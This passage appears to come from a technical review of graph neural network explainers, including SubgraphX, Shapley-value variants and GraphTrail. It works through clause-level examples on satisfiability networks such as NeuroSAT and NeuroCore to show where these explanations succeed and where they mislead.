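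*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the network and the explainer, and measures the explainer's accuracy against the known explanations. On a synthetic graph with about 300 nodes and 970 edges, an average of 5.6 edits lowered PGExplainer's accuracy from 0.64 to 0.38 and changed 0.2% of the predicted labels. Fifteen random edits lowered its accuracy by 0.001. The attack targeted PGExplainer, but in a single run the same edits also lowered GNNExplainer's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.40.

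In that experiment, the attack left the labels unchanged but moved the average probability of the originally predicted class by 0.14, compared with 0.009 under random edits. The network therefore responded differently to the edited graph, so some change in the explanation may be correct. Li and colleagues only hypothesise that small edits that preserve the prediction also preserve what the model has learned to use.

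That hypothesis is harder to accept for combinatorial problems. In NeuroSAT's training pairs, changing the sign of one literal makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. An edit can also add a shorter contradiction to a formula that was already unsatisfiable, which leaves the label unchanged, and a good explainer might then switch to the new contradiction. A fair stability test would have to confirm that the old contradiction is still the relevant one. Randomly renumbering the variables and clauses would be a cleaner test, because it changes neither the formula's meaning nor the network's output.

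The same experiment shows that cosine similarity can be misleading. On the 300-node graph, the masks before and after the attack had a similarity of 0.975, compared with 0.945 for random edits, yet only the attack damaged accuracy. Two masks can have a high average similarity, such as He and colleagues report, and still differ in the few edges that make up the explanation.

The study also independently compares the two explainers before any attack. GNNExplainer was more accurate than PGExplainer on all six synthetic datasets with results for both, by between 0.01 and 0.10, which reverses the ranking that Luo and colleagues found. The study used different graphs and a different accuracy measure, ran each dataset only once, and trained PGExplainer for 10 passes instead of 30, so it does not replicate their experiments. Even so, the advantage of learning from many instances may depend on the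 data and the training settings. A researcher working with planted motifs can choose those settings by checking explanations against the motif, but a network that finds tours or cliques usually has no agreed explanation to check against.

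## Explainers that search for subgraphs with Shapley values: SubgraphX

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer give each edge its own weight, although an edge's effect on a prediction can depend on which other edges are present. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which scores whole subgraphs. It uses a tree search to propose connected subgraphs and scores them with a measure based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. SubgraphX needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients or weights.

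### The Shapley value of a clause

A cooperative game consists of a set of players $P$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to every group of players, called a coalition. The Shapley value of player $i$ is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the players could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

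The difference in brackets is what $i$ adds to the coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the players in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley values of all players add up to $v(P) - v(\emptyset)$, interchangeable players get equal values, and a player that never changes the value of a coalition gets 0.

An example is the formula with clauses $c_1 = (x)$, $c_2 = (\neg x)$, $c_3 = (\neg x \lor y)$ and $c_4 = (\neg y)$. The clauses are the players, and a set of clauses is worth 1 if it is unsatisfiable and 0 otherwise. The formula has two minimal unsatisfiable cores. One is $\{c_1, c_2\}$, which requires $x$ to be both true and false. The other is $\{c_1, c_3, c_4\}$, where $c_1$ makes $x$ true, $c_3$ then makes $y$ true, and $c_4$ requires $y$ to be false.

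Four clauses can join in 24 orders. The table groups them by the clauses that come before $c_1$.

| Clauses before $c_1$ | Number of orders | Does $c_1$ complete a contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | no |
| $c_2$ | 2 | yes |
| $c_3$ | 2 | no |
| $c_4$ | 2 | no |
| $c_2, c_3$ | 2 | yes |
| $c_2, c_4$ | 2 | yes |
| $c_3, c_4$ | 2 | yes |
| $c_2, c_3, c_4$ | 6 | yes |

So $c_1$ completes a contradiction in 14 of the 24 orders, and its Shapley value is 7/12. $c_2$ completes one when $c_1$ comes before it but $c_3$ and $c_4$ do not both come before it. The earlier clauses must then be exactly $\{c_1\}$, $\{c_1, c_3\}$ or $\{c_1, c_4\}$, which gives 6 orders and a value of 1/4. $c_3$ completes one only when the earlier clauses are exactly $c_1$ and $c_4$, which gives 2 orders and a value of 1/12. $c_4$ has the same value, because it completes one only when the earlier clauses are exactly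 $c_1$ and $c_3$. The four values add up to 1.

### A ranking and a sufficient set answer different questions

The Shapley value of a clause measures how often it creates the first contradiction when clauses are added in random order. A minimal sufficient set, or core, is a set of clauses that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one were removed. In the example, $c_2$ has three times the value of $c_3$, yet the core $\{c_1, c_3, c_4\}$ contains $c_3$ and not $c_2$. Keeping the two highest-ranked clauses gives the core $\{c_1, c_2\}$, and keeping three only adds a redundant clause to it, so neither choice recovers the other core.

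A ranking can also miss every core. In the formula with the one-literal clauses $x_1$, $\neg x_1$, $x_2$ and $\neg x_2$, all four clauses are interchangeable, so each has a value of 1/4. The top two clauses could therefore be $x_1$ and $x_2$, which do not contradict each other.

The missing information is about which clauses work together. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, use a quantity called the Möbius interaction, which is what a set of players achieves beyond the contributions of its smaller subsets:

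$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

In the four-clause formula, $m$ is 1 for $\{c_1, c_2\}$, 1 for $\{c_1, c_3, c_4\}$, −1 for all four clauses together, and 0 for every other set. The −1 is needed because the full formula has value 1, but the interactions of the two cores add up to 2. The interactions therefore show both cores. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members, so $c_1$ gets $1/2 + 1/3 - 1/4 = 7/12$, which no longer shows the cores separately.

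SubgraphX avoids part of this problem by treating the whole candidate subgraph as one player and every node outside it as a player of its own. Applied to clauses, with $v$ as before, the same formula gives these scores:

| Candidate | Unsatisfiable on its own? | Is the rest satisfiable? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{c_1, c_2\}$ | yes | yes | 1 |
| $\{c_1, c_3, c_4\}$ | yes | yes | 1 |
| $\{c_1, c_2, c_3\}$ | yes | yes | 1 |
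| $\{c_1, c_3\}$ | no | yes | 2/3 |
| $\{c_2, c_3\}$ | no | yes | 1/2 |
| $\{c_3, c_4\}$ | no | no | 1/6 |

A candidate scores 1 only if it is both sufficient and necessary, because it has to change the output in every coalition, including the empty one and the one that contains everything else. Both cores score 1, and so does $\{c_1, c_2, c_3\}$, because adding a redundant clause does not lower the score. Minimality therefore has to come from a limit on size.

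A score below 1 can reflect either sufficiency or necessity. In the formula with two separate contradictions, $\{x_1, \neg x_1\}$ is sufficient but not necessary, and $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is necessary but not sufficient, yet both score 2/3. A user who wants a set of clauses that proves unsatisfiability would therefore have to check each candidate with a solver.

All these numbers are based on a flawless solver's answers about the formula. SubgraphX instead uses the network's output, the probability it gives the predicted class on an altered input. If the network only counted clauses, the four clauses in the example would correctly get equal Shapley values.

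### The search

SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search to look for the highest-scoring connected subgraph within a size limit. The root of the search tree is the full input graph. Each branch deletes one node and its edges, and if this disconnects the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest connected component. Each pass through the tree continues until the remaining subgraph meets the size limit.

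At each step, SubgraphX chooses the deletion $a$ that maximises

$$Q(a) + \lambda\, R(a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1 + C(a)}$$

$R(a)$ is the Shapley score of the subgraph left after the deletion. $C(a)$ is the number of earlier passes that made this deletion at this point, and the sum runs over all deletions available there. $Q(a)$ is the average score of the final subgraphs those passes reached. The constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly the search favours rarely tried deletions.

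Suppose that 16 passes have reached the same point in the search and $\lambda$ is 5. Fifteen of them made the same deletion, with $R = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.6$, and one made a different deletion, with $R = 0.4$ and $Q = 0.5$. The rule gives the first deletion a score of $0.6 + 5 \times 0.5 \times 4/16 = 1.225$ and the second $0.5 + 5 \times 0.4 \times 4/2 = 4.5$, so the next pass makes the second deletion. As the counts grow, $Q$ matters more. Yuan and colleagues ran 20 passes and returned the best of the final subgraphs.

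They also considered only 12 deletions at each step, choosing either the nodes with the fewest neighbours or those with the most. They compared the two choices on 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms. They measured fidelity, which is the average drop in the predicted class's probability when the features of the explanation's nodes are set to zero. Starting with the least connected atoms took 107 seconds per molecule and gave a fidelity of 0.66, while starting with the most connected took 22 seconds and gave 0.61. Deleting a well-connected atom often splits the molecule, which shrinks the candidate subgraph quickly but can discard a useful piece.

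### Sampled coalitions and the limit on players

Computing a candidate's exact Shapley value requires evaluating every coalition of nodes outside it, and the number of coalitions doubles with each additional node. To reduce the computation, SubgraphX considers only nodes within $L$ edges of the candidate, where $L$ is the number of message-passing rounds. It then samples 100 coalitions of these nodes and averages how much adding the candidate to each one changes the model's prediction.

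Yuan and colleagues measured the savings on 50 molecules from the same dataset:

| Method | Time per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, nearby players, all coalitions | over 10 hours | not available |
| Tree search, all players, 1,000 sampled coalitions | 865 s | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX: nearby players, 100 sampled coalitions | 78 s | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 16 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, plus 362 s of training | 0.18 |

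Sampling made the method feasible, but the benefit of limiting the players is less clear. Yuan and colleagues credit their approximations with an 11-fold speed-up over the version with all players. However, that version also drew ten times as many samples, which explains most of the difference. They reasonably used more samples because there were more players to choose from, but the comparison therefore doesn't show how much limiting the players helped.

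The fidelity test favours SubgraphX. It sets the features of the explanation's nodes to zero and measures the drop in predicted probability, and SubgraphX scores subgraphs by averaging the same kind of drop. GNNExplainer looks for a subgraph that is sufficient for the prediction, so a test of sufficiency could have produced a smaller gap.

SubgraphX needs many runs of the network even with sampling. Each sampled coalition takes two runs, one with the candidate and one without it, so scoring 12 possible deletions with 100 coalitions each takes 2,400 runs. Shrinking a 25-node graph to 14 nodes can take 11 deletions, or about 26,000 runs for a single pass if none of the scores are already known. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) identify this rescoring of every candidate as the method's bottleneck in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*.

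Sampling also adds noise. If the contributions are 0 or 1, as in the clause example, 100 samples estimate a value of 7/12 with a standard error of 0.05. Sampling can easily rank two candidates in the wrong order if their true scores differ by less than that. The search returns the candidate with the highest of many noisy scores, so that score also tends to be too high.

The average approximates the Shapley value only if each coalition is sampled with the probability in the formula. One way to do this is to draw a random order of the players and take those that come before the candidate. Yuan and colleagues do not specify the sampling probabilities in their pseudocode. If all coalitions were equally likely, $c_1$ would get 5/8 instead of 7/12, because it completes a contradiction in five of the eight rows of the table above.

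The players are limited on the assumption that a subgraph interacts mostly with nodes whose messages can reach it. But when a network makes a prediction about a whole graph, it also combines all the node vectors in a final step called the readout, where distant nodes can interact. Muschalik and colleagues prove that these interactions vanish if the readout is linear, such as a sum or a mean followed by one linear layer. They also trained two versions of a two-round network on molecules and found that the version with a non-linear readout had interactions between nodes too far apart to exchange messages. They warn that SubgraphX and several related methods rely on the implicit assumption that such interactions are negligible.

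In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on molecules and sentences, the readout took the maximum over all nodes, which is a non-linear operation. If a distant node already supplies the maximum, adding the candidate subgraph may change nothing. SubgraphX does not capture this because it zeroes the features of every node outside the player set in all of its samples. It also scores probabilities, which are a non-linear function of the network's raw scores.

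The formula with two separate contradictions shows how this limit could mislead. The clauses $x_2$ and $\neg x_2$ have no path to $x_1$ and $\neg x_1$, so they are never players when SubgraphX scores $\{x_1, \neg x_1\}$. If the value function is the flawless solver and the distant clauses count as absent, the score rises from 2/3 to 1, which makes this contradiction look necessary even though the formula has another one. The limit has no effect on routing problems because the graph is complete.

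### Nodes with zero features

To evaluate a coalition without the other nodes, SubgraphX sets their features to zero but leaves them and their edges in the graph. Yuan and colleagues chose this over deleting the nodes because graphs are very sensitive to changes in structure. A network trained on whole molecules has never processed fragments of them, so its output on a fragment may be meaningless.

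A node with zero features still takes part in message passing. In the row A–B–C with starting values 1, 2 and 4 and the update weights used earlier, B reaches 8 after two rounds. Deleting C lowers this to 3.5. Setting C's starting value to zero lowers it only to 4, because C still receives a message from B in the first round and sends part of it back in the second.

The difference is larger when a graph's information lies in its edges. In NeuroSAT, every clause starts with the same vector. Zeroing that vector does not remove the clause, because after one round the clause has received messages from its literals and continues to pass on information about them. The reason for avoiding deletion is also weaker here, since deleting a clause still leaves an ordinary formula. Deleting a literal node is riskier, because it would turn $(x \lor y)$ into the stricter clause $(x)$.

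Zero can also be a meaningful input. A customer with zero coordinates is still a customer, located in a corner of the map, and in a shortest-path network a distance of zero marks the source. Muschalik and colleagues replace masked features with their average over the graph. This avoids extreme values but fails when all nodes start with the same features, because the average then equals the original features, masking changes nothing, and every Shapley value is 0.

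### Scattered evidence

SubgraphX considers only connected subgraphs, on the grounds that disconnected nodes are hard for people to understand. But a network may well rely on evidence in separate places. Suppose a network bases a prediction on the two ends of a row of seven nodes. Any connected subgraph that contains both ends contains all seven nodes, so with a limit of five nodes, SubgraphX can return at most one end.

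For unsatisfiable formulas, the restriction to connected subgraphs does less harm than it might appear, provided the graph connects clauses that share a variable. The clauses of a minimal core are always connected through shared variables. If they split into two groups with no variable in common, each group would be satisfiable because the core is minimal, and the two satisfying assignments could be combined to satisfy the whole core, which is a contradiction.

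Whether the core is also connected in the graph depends on the encoding. In a literal-clause graph without edges between $x$ and $\neg x$, the four-clause formula splits into three pieces. One contains $c_1$, another $c_2$ and $c_3$, and the last $c_4$, so no connected subgraph contains a core. Adding the negation edges joins the pieces. The core $\{c_1, c_2\}$ then takes four nodes, two clauses and two literals, but $\{c_1, c_3, c_4\}$ takes seven of the graph's eight nodes, too many to explain much. A network that counts clauses is harder to explain, because its evidence is spread across the whole graph and no small subgraph, connected or not, would represent it.

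Bui and colleagues propose MAGE, an explainer that returns several connected subgraphs, with limits on their number and total size. It first estimates how strongly each pair of nodes interacts, then solves an optimisation problem to group strongly interacting nodes. Because it computes the interactions only once, it avoids SubgraphX's repeated scoring. It can also return subgraphs that count against the prediction.

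MAGE is based on the Myerson value, a variant of the Shapley value that scores a disconnected coalition as the sum of its connected pieces' values. Bui and colleagues argue that disconnected graphs may be unlike anything in the network's training data, so its outputs on them can distort the Shapley value. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) make a related argument in *GStarX*, using a sentence that calls a film good-natured and "not a bad way to spend an hour". In the graph of the sentence, "not" connects to "good" only through "bad". The ordinary Shapley value still considers the coalition of "not" and "good", which lowers the importance of "good" even though the sentence never combines the two words. GStarX uses another structure-aware value that gives such coalitions no weight, and it returns the highest-scoring nodes whether or not they are connected.

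These variants suit networks in which distant nodes do not interact. If distant nodes do interact, the variants can credit the wrong node. Take a row of three nodes and a network that outputs 1 if both end nodes are present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value gives each end 1/2 and the middle node 0. The Myerson value gives all three nodes 1/3, since it counts the two ends together only when the middle node connects them. In the literal-clause graph without negation edges, the Myerson value would likewise evaluate the clauses $x$ and $\neg x$ separately and leave out their contradiction. The ordinary Shapley value therefore seems safer for combinatorial problems unless the graph's edges contain every relation that matters.

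### Exact values

Computing Shapley values exactly would avoid the errors that sampling and limiting the players may cause. *QGShap* (Jena, Shivottam and Mishra, 2025) enumerates all coalitions of nodes, runs the network on each with zero-filling, and combines the results with a quantum algorithm. The number of steps this algorithm needs to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for ordinary sampling.

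The QGShap experiments used a simulated quantum computer and test graphs of at most eight nodes. They took about 31 and 42 hours on two synthetic datasets. The four-clause formula's literal-clause graph has eight nodes, so the formula is about as large as QGShap could handle in this setting. On one dataset, QGShap and SubgraphX both ranked the target nodes correctly every time. On the other, QGShap's accuracy for the top two nodes was 1.00 and SubgraphX's was 0.79.

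The quantum step in QGShap adds little for graphs of eight nodes. As Jena and colleagues describe the procedure, the network first processes every coalition of nodes, of which there are only 256. An ordinary computer could then apply the Shapley formula directly to the stored outputs. The quantum algorithm estimates the Shapley values to within an error, so "exact" describes the enumeration of coalitions better than the final values. QGShap is more useful for checking faster explainers on tiny graphs than for avoiding the exponential number of coalitions.

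Muschalik and colleagues make much more progress with an ordinary algorithm, GraphSHAP-IQ, which exploits the structure of the network. With a linear readout, the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one node's neighbourhood. Any set of nodes not contained in a single neighbourhood therefore has a Möbius interaction of 0, so the algorithm can skip it. For a molecule with 30 atoms, it needed 7,693 runs of the network instead of about a billion.

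GraphSHAP-IQ would be practical mainly for shallow networks on sparse graphs, because its saving depends on small neighbourhoods. It needs at most $n \cdot 2^{k}$ runs, where $n$ is the number of nodes and $k$ is the size of the largest neighbourhood. It saves nothing on a complete routing graph, where every neighbourhood is the whole graph. NeuroSAT's average over literal scores is a suitable readout if one explains the raw score rather than the probability, but NeuroSAT runs so many rounds that a node's neighbourhood can grow to cover most of a connected formula.

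### From Shapley rankings to Boolean formulas

SubgraphX explains one prediction at a time. *GRAPHTRAIL* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) uses Shapley values to summarise a network's behaviour over a whole dataset as a Boolean formula, such as "a ring and a nitro group are present". This formula describes when the network predicts a class, and is different from an input formula in a satisfiability problem.

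GraphTrail starts from the computation tree of each node, which contains all the paths along which messages reach the node in $L$ rounds. Two nodes with identical trees always end up with the same vector, so the trees contain everything the network can use. A dataset has at most as many distinct trees as nodes, which is far fewer than the number of possible subgraphs.

These trees are the players. To value a coalition of trees, GraphTrail computes each graph's output using only the vectors of nodes whose trees are in the coalition, then measures how well the outputs predict the correct labels. It estimates the Shapley values by sampling and keeps the highest-ranked trees. On most datasets, accuracy levels off at about 50 trees. An evolutionary search then combines the kept trees with AND, OR, NOT and exclusive OR, looking for a short formula that matches the network's predictions as often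 as possible.

Armgaan and colleagues tested the formulas on the synthetic dataset BAMultiShapes and three molecular datasets. The table shows the share of test graphs on which the formula and the network agreed, and the result when they picked the trees at random.

| Dataset | Trees chosen by Shapley value | Trees chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| MUTAG | 0.82 | 0.68 |
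| Mutagenicity | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| NCI1 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The Shapley ranking clearly helps, though the formulas' predictions still differ from the network's on more than a quarter of the graphs in the two larger molecule datasets. On all four datasets, the formulas matched the network's predictions more often than they matched the true labels, as an explanation of the network should. In BAMultiShapes, a graph belongs to one class if it contains exactly two of three shapes (a house, a grid and a wheel) and to the other class if it doesn't. GraphTrail found houses and grids but did not fully recover this rule. Armgaan and colleagues point out that the network may not have learned it either.

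High agreement can also be uninformative. With one architecture, the formula agreed with the network on every BAMultiShapes test graph, but the network's accuracy was 50% on a two-class task. The network had probably learned to give almost every graph the same answer, which a constant formula could match.

GraphTrail's formulas can express whether a tree is present but not how often it occurs, so they could not describe a network that counts clauses. To show the trees to people, Armgaan and colleagues replace each one with the neighbourhood that most often produces it. But different neighbourhoods can produce the same tree, and swapping one for another does not change how well the formula agrees with the network. For example, all clause nodes have the same computation tree in the two formulas of Peltonen and Wattenhofer that some networks cannot distinguish, so a picture of the contradictory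 clauses next to that tree would be misleading.

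## Explaining predictions about Boolean satisfiability

Satisfiability should suit explainers better than most combinatorial problems because it has a logically defined candidate for the correct explanation, the unsatisfiable core. Whether a core explains a network's prediction depends on how the network reaches that prediction, which researchers have studied most closely in NeuroSAT.

### NeuroSAT's votes and training pairs

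NeuroSAT stores a vector of 128 numbers at each literal and each clause and runs for 26 rounds. Its prediction comes from the average of the literals' final scores, known as votes. For a formula with $n$ variables, and so $2n$ literals, this gives:

$$P(\text{satisfiable}) = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{\ell} \mathrm{vote}(\ell)\Big)$$

Selsam and colleagues generated each training pair by adding random clauses to a formula until a classical solver found it unsatisfiable. For example, the clauses $(x \lor y)$, $(x \lor \neg y)$ and $(\neg x \lor z)$ all hold when the three variables are true, but adding $(\neg x \lor \neg z)$ makes the formula unsatisfiable. Any assignment that satisfies the earlier clauses must make both literals of the last clause false, or it would satisfy the whole formula. Changing the sign of either literal therefore makes the formula satisfiable again. If the last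 clause becomes $(x \lor \neg z)$, setting all three variables to true satisfies the formula.

This procedure also guarantees that every core of the unsatisfiable formula contains the last clause, because the formula is satisfiable without it. Each pair therefore has one clause known to be necessary for unsatisfiability, although the network may not rely on it.

On test formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT's overall accuracy was 85%, but it correctly classified 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas and only 73% of the satisfiable ones. The literals' votes may explain this difference. For several rounds, almost every literal votes weakly for "unsatisfiable". When NeuroSAT correctly classifies a formula as satisfiable, a few literals then change their votes, and soon afterwards all of them vote strongly for "satisfiable" and stop changing. On the other formulas, this switch never happens, and the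 votes for "unsatisfiable" stay weak. Selsam and colleagues conclude that NeuroSAT searches for a satisfying assignment and predicts "satisfiable" only once it has found one.

NeuroSAT therefore answers "unsatisfiable" by default, which is a problem for explaining that answer with an unsatisfiable core. Given 100 satisfiable and 100 unsatisfiable test formulas, NeuroSAT would classify about 27 of the satisfiable ones and 96 of the unsatisfiable ones as unsatisfiable. So about 22% of its "unsatisfiable" predictions would be for satisfiable formulas, which have no core.

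The prediction can also change with the number of rounds NeuroSAT runs, even if the formula stays the same. NeuroSAT solved fewer than 10% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables in 26 rounds, but 25% when it ran four times as long. If it predicts "unsatisfiable" for a formula after 26 rounds and "satisfiable" after 100, it gave the first answer partly because the search stopped too early, which no subgraph can show.

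### Deleting a clause and deleting a literal

GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX all test a prediction by removing or weakening parts of the graph. In a formula's literal-clause graph, node masks and edge masks have opposite effects. Removing a clause node deletes a clause, which can only make the formula easier to satisfy, because all the clauses have to hold. Removing an edge deletes a literal from a clause, which can only make the formula harder to satisfy, because a clause needs only one true literal.

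For a network that judges satisfiability without error, this determines the smallest sufficient explanation:

| What the explainer deletes | Smallest sufficient part for "unsatisfiable" | Smallest sufficient part for "satisfiable" |
|---|---|---|
| Clause nodes | The smallest core | Nothing |
| Literal-clause edges, keeping all clause nodes | Nothing | One true literal in each clause |

Deleting clauses from a satisfiable formula never makes it unsatisfiable, so the empty set of clauses is sufficient for the prediction "satisfiable", and no set of clauses is necessary for it. Deleting edges from an unsatisfiable formula never makes it satisfiable. If every edge is deleted, every clause is empty, and no assignment can satisfy an empty clause.

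The remaining two cells contain useful explanations. A core explains "unsatisfiable", and a satisfying assignment, expressed as edges, explains "satisfiable". In the satisfiable formula above, an edge explanation could keep $x$ in the first, second and last clauses and $z$ in the third. These four of the eight edges show that setting $x$ and $z$ to true satisfies the formula. The kept literals must not contradict each other, so an explanation cannot keep $x$ in one clause and $\neg x$ in another.

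By this argument, an explainer that selects nodes, such as SubgraphX, suits predictions of "unsatisfiable", provided it deletes clauses instead of setting their features to zero. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which mask edges, suit predictions of "satisfiable". If someone swaps them on an accurate network, the size penalty pushes them towards an empty explanation, which would be correct about sufficiency but uninformative.

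The edges between a literal and its negation complicate this. Deleting one makes the formula easier to satisfy, because nothing else in the graph prevents $x$ and $\neg x$ from both being true. A mask over all edges mixes these deletions with ones that make the formula harder to satisfy, so its weights would be hard to interpret. Leaving the negation edges unmasked would be safer. A similar problem arises if an explainer drops nodes that have lost all their edges. Deleting $y$ from $(x \lor y)$ makes the clause stricter, but then deleting $x$ as well would remove the clause.

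Even the useful edge explanation may not work on NeuroSAT. It reduces every clause to a single literal, while the random clauses in the training formulas have at least two literals and just over four on average. If NeuroSAT changed its prediction on such a subgraph, the cause could be the unfamiliar input rather than missing evidence.

Deletion also cannot turn one formula in a training pair into the other. Changing the sign of a literal, for example, moves an edge from $z$ to $\neg z$, which takes one deletion and one addition, and none of the three explainers adds edges. They could still find a clause whose removal changes the answer from "unsatisfiable" to "satisfiable".

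### How a core can pass the tests without being the reason

Suppose NeuroSAT correctly classifies a formula as unsatisfiable, and an explainer returns an unsatisfiable core. The core alone has no satisfying assignment either, so NeuroSAT's search for one should fail again and the prediction should stay the same. Deleting a clause that every core contains makes the formula satisfiable, so the search may now succeed and the prediction may change. The core would then look both sufficient and necessary, although NeuroSAT never detected the contradiction.

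In that case the core would correctly show which clauses affect the output, but not what the network computes from them. An accurate network that searches for assignments should respond to these deletions in the same way as an accurate one that looks for contradictions, so the responses cannot distinguish the two.

Selsam and colleagues studied NeuroSAT's votes and vectors without running a mask-learning or Shapley explainer, so they did not test this. Sharman and Hassini knew of no systematic explanations for combinatorial problems before their own, so any argument for or against cores relies on logic and on evidence about what the networks' vectors encode.

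### What networks trained on cores learn

The same architecture can learn to look for contradictions if the training data make that easier. Selsam and colleagues trained a second network, NeuroUNSAT, on unsatisfiable formulas that each contained one of three small unsatisfiable cores among random clauses. The simplest core has three clauses, $(p_1)$, $(p_2)$ and $(\neg p_1 \lor \neg p_2)$, which require two pigeons to occupy one hole without sharing it. The largest has nine clauses. They paired each formula with a satisfiable one that differed only in the sign of one literal in the core.

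NeuroUNSAT classified every test formula correctly. Unlike NeuroSAT, it predicted unsatisfiability with confidence when a formula contained a core. When Selsam and colleagues split the literals' vectors into two clusters, the core's literals formed their own cluster 98% of the time. An explainer that returned the core would probably be right about NeuroUNSAT but could misrepresent how NeuroSAT works.

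The test formulas used the same three cores as the training formulas, so NeuroUNSAT only had to recognise three patterns. Selsam and colleagues warn that, as far as they know, it is "simply memorizing a collection of specific subgraphs", and they do not expect it to recognise arbitrary cores.

Other networks learn to output cores directly. In *G4SATBench*, Li, Guo and Si (2023) trained seven networks to predict whether each variable of an unsatisfiable formula is in the core. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the seven on each type of formula. The easy random formulas have 10 to 40 variables and the medium ones 40 to 200.

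| Type of formula | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated as for NeuroSAT | 88.57–90.76% | 88.11–90.07% |
| Random, three literals per clause | 94.33–94.43% | 99.65% |
| Random, with communities of variables (CA) | 82.89–83.71% | 85.68–85.73% |
| Random, with some variables much more common (PS) | 85.27–86.20% | 87.37–88.53% |
| Clique problems | 99.93% | 99.96–99.98% |
| Dominating-set problems | 95.74–95.81% | 97.89–97.90% |
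| Vertex-cover problems | 94.43–94.49% | 99.09–99.10% |

The networks may have reached these high, nearly identical accuracies by marking almost every variable as part of the core. On medium formulas with three literals per clause, all seven scored exactly 99.65%. Li and colleagues report that core variables greatly outnumber the others in every dataset except CA, so a network that marked every variable as core would score very well on those datasets without examining the formula. The benchmark gives no accuracy for this strategy, so the scores alone are not enough to determine how much the networks learned beyond it. The spread of about two points on NeuroSAT's pairs is better evidence that the networks use some of the formula's structure.

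Two of the networks did well on types of formula they had not trained on, except for CA, where most variables lie outside the core. This also suggests that they may have mainly learned to answer "core".

Li and colleagues obtained the labels with DRAT-trim, a program that checks a solver's proof and identifies the clauses the proof used. If a formula has several cores, like the four-clause formula in the discussion of Shapley values, the label depends on which contradiction the solver used. A network could lose accuracy by marking the variables of a different core, and even a perfect score would not mean that it had found the only reason a formula is unsatisfiable.

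A rough prediction of the core can still be useful. Selsam and Bjørner (2019), in *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, trained a simplified NeuroSAT, called NeuroCore, on more than 150,000 unsatisfiable formulas with labels from the same proof checker. A classical solver repeatedly chooses a variable and tries a value for it, and NeuroCore's scores occasionally reset which variables the solver prioritizes. With NeuroCore, the solver MiniSat solved 10% more problems from a 2018 competition within the time limit. Selsam and Bjørner relied on imperfect predictions because the smallest core of some formulas includes every variable and would give the solver no guidance.

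NeuroCore's scores do not explain NeuroSAT's verdicts, which come from a network with different weights. The scores are new predictions that look like explanations, and someone could equally ask why NeuroCore gave a particular variable a high score.

NeuroCore's score for a variable need not depend on a contradiction. For example, the 21 clauses $(x_1)$, $(\neg x_1 \lor x_2)$, $(\neg x_2 \lor x_3)$, ..., $(\neg x_{19} \lor x_{20})$ and $(\neg x_{20})$ form a single core. The first clause makes every variable true in turn, but the last requires $x_{20}$ to be false. NeuroCore runs for only four rounds, so its score for $x_{10}$ depends on at most the nearest few clauses in each direction. Deleting $(x_1)$ makes the formula satisfiable, so it no longer has a core, but the score for $x_{10}$ stays the same. NeuroCore also converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so it assigns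 core probabilities even to the variables of a satisfiable formula.

### Limits on proving unsatisfiability

A satisfying assignment is easy to check, while a proof of unsatisfiability has to rule out every assignment. In *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability*, Chen and Yang (2019) conjecture that GNNs cannot learn to prove unsatisfiability in general. They point out that solvers that can do so change the formula as they work. These solvers simplify clauses after choosing a value for a variable, and many also add new clauses that they learn from failed attempts. Chen and Yang argue that a GNN cannot simulate such a solver because it passes messages on a fixed graph.

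The argument is weaker than it appears, because a network can use its vectors to keep track of changes. It could mark a clause as satisfied and then ignore it, without deleting the node. Chen and Yang do something similar when they describe how a GNN might imitate WalkSAT, a method that repeatedly changes a variable in a violated clause. In their construction, a clause's vector becomes zero when the clause is violated. Learned clauses are a more serious obstacle, because the graph has no nodes for them. Chen and Yang state that they have not proved that GNNs cannot establish unsatisfiability.

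Li and colleagues tested whether networks benefit from learned clauses by adding up to 1,000 of them to each formula. Networks trained on these extended formulas handled them much better than networks trained on the originals. They then tried to make a network's internal representation of each original formula resemble that of its extended version, but this changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every test. The networks had apparently not learned to derive the missing clauses, which fits the conjecture but does not prove it.

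Peltonen and Wattenhofer use the Weisfeiler-Leman test to prove a limit on which graphs GNNs can tell apart. The test starts by giving all literals one colour and all clauses another. In each round, every node gets a new colour that records its old colour and the colours of its neighbours. If two graphs end up with the same number of nodes of each colour, no ordinary GNN that starts with one vector for all literals and another for all clauses can tell them apart. Stronger versions of the test colour groups of $k$ nodes, and some more elaborate GNNs match their power to distinguish graphs.

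Their main theorem is that no fixed group size is enough for the test to separate all satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. For every $n$, there are a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable formula, each with a number of variables and clauses proportional to $n$, that the test cannot distinguish even with groups of $n$ nodes.

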